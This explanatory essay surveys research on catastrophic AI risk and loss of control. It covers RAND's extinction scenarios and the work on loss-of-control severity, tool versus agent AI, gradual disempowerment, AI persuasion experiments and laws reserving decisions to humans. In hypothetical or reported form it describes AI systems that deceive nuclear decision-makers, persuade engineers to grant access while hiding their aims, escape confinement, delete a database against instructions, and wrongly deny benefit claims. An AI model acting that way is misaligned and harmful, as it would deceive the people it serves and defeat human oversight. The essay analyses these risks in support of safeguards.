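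The first scenario was nuclear war. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report considers three ways AI could cause one. A government could deliberately give AI a part in its nuclear decisions. AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data. Or it could take control of nuclear systems through computer networks without authorisation. The researchers found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus warheads held by nine countries, Vermeer expects some people would survive. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

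The researchers couldn't determine whether a pathogen was likely to cause human extinction, but they couldn't rule it out. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, which means changing the climate deliberately to do harm. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, but says it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

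The three conclusions depend on different barriers:

| Scenario | RAND's conclusion | Main barrier to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible route to extinction | Some people would survive even if every warhead were launched |
| Pathogens | Can't be ruled out | Isolated communities, and AI's need for human helpers or very capable robots |
| Geoengineering | A true extinction threat, with an unclear role for AI | Control of chemical plants, and monitoring that would notice the gases |

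The nuclear conclusion rests on human resilience, so it does not support the claim that AI is limited by the decisions people let it make. It assumes that this limit has failed completely, and it would hold even if AI had access to every launch system in the world. That is no reason to grant such access, since Vermeer calls such a war cataclysmic. Resilience would not protect anyone in the geoengineering scenario, so safety there depends entirely on who controls the factories and whether anyone is checking. The pathogen conclusion depends on both resilience and this kind of oversight.

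### The four things an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all of the following to cause extinction:

1. The objective of causing it.
2. Control over key physical systems, such as the means of launching weapons or making chemicals.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Only the second requirement is directly about what people connect AI to. The third is a way around it, because an AI that can persuade an engineer to open a system doesn't need access at the start. The fourth is the most reassuring for now, because power stations and data centres need staff, and an AI that killed those workers would soon lose its electricity.

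That protection will weaken if robots take over maintenance. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries", though it adds that existing safeguards for such machines could reduce the danger if people apply them properly. A company that buys robots to stack shelves may be giving AI access to the physical world without realizing it if the maker can change what the robots do overnight.

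Needing four things at once sounds very demanding. If each had a 10% chance of being present and they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. But they aren't independent. Suppose that the objective and the persuasive ability still have a 10% chance each, but that a persuasive system has a 50% chance of talking its way into the physical systems, and a system with that access has a 50% chance of arranging its own maintenance. The chance of all four is then:

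0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025

That is one in 400, or 25 times as high. These numbers are made up, and RAND didn't estimate any such probabilities, but the example shows why a list of requirements is less comforting when meeting one makes the next easier to meet.

### What a study of scenarios can establish

A single convincing scenario would refute the claim that none exists, and geoengineering comes close to being one. Failing to find one proves much less, because the team examined only three methods, and an AI might use a fourth or combine several. The Sociable quotes the report's warning that a society that had barely survived one catastrophe would be far more vulnerable to the next.

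Counting only extinction also leaves out seizures of power that most people survive. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which is believable when the task is to kill everyone. But people who seize power seldom do that. They take over enough of the army, the money and the communications that resistance looks hopeless. An AI, or a small group of people with one, could do the same without meeting RAND's fourth requirement, since plenty of people would be left to run the power stations.

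RAND's researchers disagree about how much AI threatens humanity. In a panel discussion that The Debrief reported, two thought AI wasn't an irreversible threat at the time, and one of them cited how resilient humanity has been. Two others thought AI did threaten humanity's future, and noted that extinction isn't the only catastrophe it could cause.

### A scale for losing control

Researchers use "loss of control" for situations where people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that published definitions differ on how severe a situation must be to count. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, this includes a programming agent that deletes a database after its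 user told it to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition excludes that case because it requires no clear path to regaining control.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the cost. They placed these 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from doing more and stopping whatever it has already set going. They then divided the graph into three regions:

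- **Deviation:** events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, with losses below about $1.4 billion.
- **Bounded loss of control:** events that do great damage and are difficult but possible to contain.
- **Strict loss of control:** events that are as severe as possible and permanent, such as human extinction.

The $1.4 billion figure is the threshold that the US government set in 2011 for calling a cyberattack on data a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. None of the 12 scenarios fell below it. Eight were bounded and four were strict. The 2026 incidents were probably deviations by this standard.

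To place an event on the graph, Stix and colleagues convert its cost in dollars to a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $550 trillion, their worst-case figure, scores 100, and a cost of $1.4 billion scores 62. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points.

The graph's weakness is that Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both axes, so a scenario's severity always equals its persistence. They argue that the two are nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios because harm that lasts longer usually costs more. But the graph can't show cases where severity and persistence differ. A program that nobody can remove from the internet but that only slows down printers is very persistent and hardly severe, while a brief failure in a missile warning system could be severe but not persistent. Stix and colleagues list such cases as a subject for future research.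 The difference matters for the permission limit because people can take permissions back from a system only if they still have time to act.

### What an AI is connected to and what it is authorised to do

Stix and colleagues think it is too early to base safeguards on an AI's capabilities, because experts don't agree on which capabilities would lead to loss of control, or at what level. They recommend looking at three things outside the system instead.

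An AI's deployment context is where people use it and what for. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is in a military setting, but it poses much less risk than one that helps choose targets. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research among the high-stakes settings. They say people should refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

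Affordances are the resources and opportunities an AI can use to affect the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. Permissions are the actions it is authorised to take with them. Stix and colleagues advise people to ask whether a task needs each affordance, list everything the affordance would make possible, including anything harmful, and keep permissions to the minimum.

Affordances correspond closely to technical reach. The advice to list what each affordance makes possible is sound, because the companies whose agents escaped in 2026 hadn't managed to do that. The advice on permissions helps only if software enforces them, since a sentence in the agent's instructions didn't protect Summer Yue's email.

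Stix and colleagues don't expect such limits to last. They argue that AI will keep getting more capable, that giving it access to important systems will bring more money and strategic advantage, and that society will therefore reach a "state of vulnerability". In this state, some AI has, or could get, everything it needs to cause loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning the AI's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary malfunction. Nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction, so they conclude that every deployment would then risk loss of control.

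If the chance of disaster is p each year and never changes, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, this comes to 63% after a century and keeps rising towards 100%. But if safeguards improve enough to halve the annual risk every ten years, the total never goes above about 18%. So under this argument, disaster is nearly inevitable only if safeguards stop improving relative to the danger. Stix and colleagues think that people could hold off disaster indefinitely with good monitoring, testing and emergency plans, although it would be difficult.

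Much of the argument also follows from the definition of the state of vulnerability, because a society in that state already has everything in place for a catastrophe except the trigger. Whether people would let a society reach that state is a harder question.

### Why people might give up the decisions themselves

One proposal for making AI safe is to build only tools. A tool AI works out an answer and shows it to a person, who decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that people won't be content with AIs that leave the decisions to them, for two reasons.

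The first is speed. A person who checks each decision slows down a faster AI, much as physical tests slow down a rocket project, and the proportional slowdown grows as the AI improves. If an AI needs ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person needs ten to check it, removing the person doubles the speed. Once the AI needs only one minute, removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast.

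The person may also stop adding anything. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mainly prepare the program's openings.

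The second reason is that acting makes an AI better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a question, while a tool has to work with what it is given. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer and so can do whatever the tool does. This assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back. The proof also covers only performance, and an owner who worries about safety wants an AI that can't act, not one that can act but usually doesn't.

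Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but says there will always be pressure to adopt them. As of 2026, Gwern's essay looks largely right about what companies would build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It site, which campaigns against building superintelligence, says that AI companies are trying to turn their models into agents because users want agents and building them makes business sense.

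However, there are many options between a tool that only gives advice and an agent that can do anything. A trading program can buy and sell in microseconds without anyone approving each trade, but the exchange can still cut it off when its losses pass a fixed amount. Limits like this add almost no delay, so competition creates much less pressure to remove them, but they have to be in place before they are needed. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software, which traded only where the firm had let it trade.

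*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) extends the argument from single decisions to whole industries and armies. Organisations differ in how much they leave to AI. Those that leave more to it can work faster and more cheaply, so they grow, and their rivals copy them or shrink. Eventually the typical organisation leaves a great deal to AI, even if hardly anyone wanted that. The paper compares this process to natural selection, which needs only variation, some way for traits to persist, and an advantage for some traits over others.

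A small game shows how this can trap people who understand it perfectly well. Two firms each decide whether to have staff check what their AI does. The table gives their profits, in invented units:

| | Firm B checks | Firm B doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A checks** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A doesn't check** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B each earn more by not checking, whatever the other does. Both therefore stop checking and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept checking. If the law made each firm pay 2 for the harm its unchecked AI does, a firm that didn't check would earn 2 instead of 4 when the other checks, and 0 instead of 2 when the other doesn't. Checking would then be the better choice in both cases.

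The competition argument is strongest where mistakes harm somebody else, or where nobody can trace them. It is weaker where failures are visible and the firm suffers the consequences, as Cruise did when it lost its licence for self-driving cars. Competition is a particular problem between armed forces, because no court can hold one country liable for the risks it imposes on another.

### Gradual disempowerment

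Competition could also change who has influence over society as a whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI seizing power or even trying to. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they can't work without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
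2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in more and more of these roles.
3. People lose the leverage that came from being needed. A strike, a boycott or a refusal to obey orders matters less when a machine can do the job.
4. The losses reinforce each other. Companies that run mostly on AI use their wealth to influence laws and media, and governments that tax those companies have less reason to listen to citizens.
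5. Eventually people can't change course, even if most of them want to.

A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers loses 8% of its income if a tenth of them stop working in protest. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and workers only 20%, the same protest costs the government 2%, so the workers have less leverage even though they still have the right to strike.

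Even if the permission limit holds at each of these steps, so that the AI does only what people allow, they can come to depend on it too much to switch it off. In a hypothetical city, an AI drafts decisions on housing benefit and an official signs each one. The drafts are good, so the city lets the AI decide the simple cases, then most of the others, and stops replacing officials who retire. Ten years later the AI starts refusing eligible people. The council still has the legal right to switch it off, but nobody is left who can process 40,000 claims by hand, so nobody would get paid if it did.

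One good objection to the larger argument is that people can have power without being needed for their work. Pensioners don't work, but politicians pay close attention to them because they vote. People could also own the companies that replace them, directly or through the state. Norway gets a great deal of money from oil and remains a democracy, although oil money has helped rulers in many other countries ignore their citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that the institutions a country has before the change comes matter a lot.

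Another objection is that if everyone had an AI that really served their interests, these AIs would warn them and help them organise. This would help but might not be enough. In the game with two firms, an adviser completely loyal to Firm A would tell it to stop checking, because that is best for A whatever B does. The firms need an agreement that both will keep, and loyal advisers could help negotiate one but couldn't make rivals honour it.

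The argument also depends on AI replacing people in nearly every important role, but most American firms still weren't using AI in the summer of 2026. Nobody can test the later steps yet. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their taxonomy because its nature is uncertain, so their graph of scenarios doesn't include it. Disempowerment could happen without a malfunction or an AI that wants power, and it could be well under way before anyone could point to the damage.

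### Persuading the person who decides

People could also keep their jobs and authority while an AI persuades them to make decisions that further its goals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first experiment, each person rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to increase their agreement, and then rated it again. The typical chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of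 these debaters came back after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
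| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

No individual did better than the AI's average once the researchers had allowed for chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In the last experiment, on donations to Save the Children, the AI had the large lead over professional canvassers mentioned earlier.

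The AI seems to have won by saying more. The debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write about 51 words at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

These were short chats with strangers who had nothing to lose by changing their minds. An engineer asked by an AI for a password would have more reason to be suspicious, could ask a colleague and might lose her job for sharing it. The shifts were also modest, at about 13 points out of 100 for the AI in the first experiment. But small differences can change the result of a vote. Suppose that all five members of a board oppose a plan, and each separately talks to someone who favours it. If each has a 48% chance of being persuaded, a majority will support the plan 46% of the time. If the chance is 30%, a typical figure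 for the human persuaders, this happens 16% of the time. Real board members also talk to each other, which could make a majority more or less likely, but the board's formal authority stays the same either way.

The experiment that slowed the AI down also suggests a practical safeguard. An organisation could let an AI argue for more access only in short written requests that someone reads the next day. This would remove the advantage the study found, but also some of the speed that made the AI worth having.

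### Rules that reserve decisions to people

People can resist these pressures by settling in advance which decisions must stay with humans, and governments have begun to do this.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political statement, not a treaty. It provides for no inspections, doesn't define human control and doesn't commit the other seven nuclear-armed states. It may well hold, because neither the United States nor China would gain much competitive advantage from letting a machine start a nuclear war.

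But the statement covers only the final decision. A president who has perhaps ten minutes to respond to a warning depends on whatever produced the warning. An AI could read the sensors, judge the attack to be real and rank the options, and this would still comply with the statement as long as a human made the final decision. This is close to the second of RAND's routes to nuclear war, in which AI deceives the people in charge. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons.

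The United States and China have kept talking since then. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, and the US government announced a channel for AI incidents. The channel could help one country quickly learn that an attack came from a runaway agent and not from the other's government, but it doesn't reserve any decisions for people.

The European Union's AI Act covers civilian uses in much more detail. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, policing and parts of critical infrastructure. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the training and authority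 to do it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law that entered into force in July delayed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover one of the settings where competition is hardest to restrain.

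Even when Article 14 applies, it mostly requires that a person be able to step in, not that a person make the decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, a company could comply with a well-trained overseer and a working stop button, and the overseer might still agree with the system every time.

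The General Data Protection Regulation, an older European law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. A German credit agency, SCHUFA, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided whom to lend to. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it, even if the bank formally makes the final decision.

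That approach could be used more widely, but it still checks one decision at a time. Neither the regulation nor Article 14 requires an organisation to keep enough skilled staff to do the work if it has to switch the AI off. Airlines have their pilots practise flying by hand, partly because autopilots leave them little chance to do it. A city that used AI to decide benefit claims could likewise have its officials process a random sample without the AI every month. This would cost money, but if the city could no longer manage without the AI, it would find out while it still had time to hire people.
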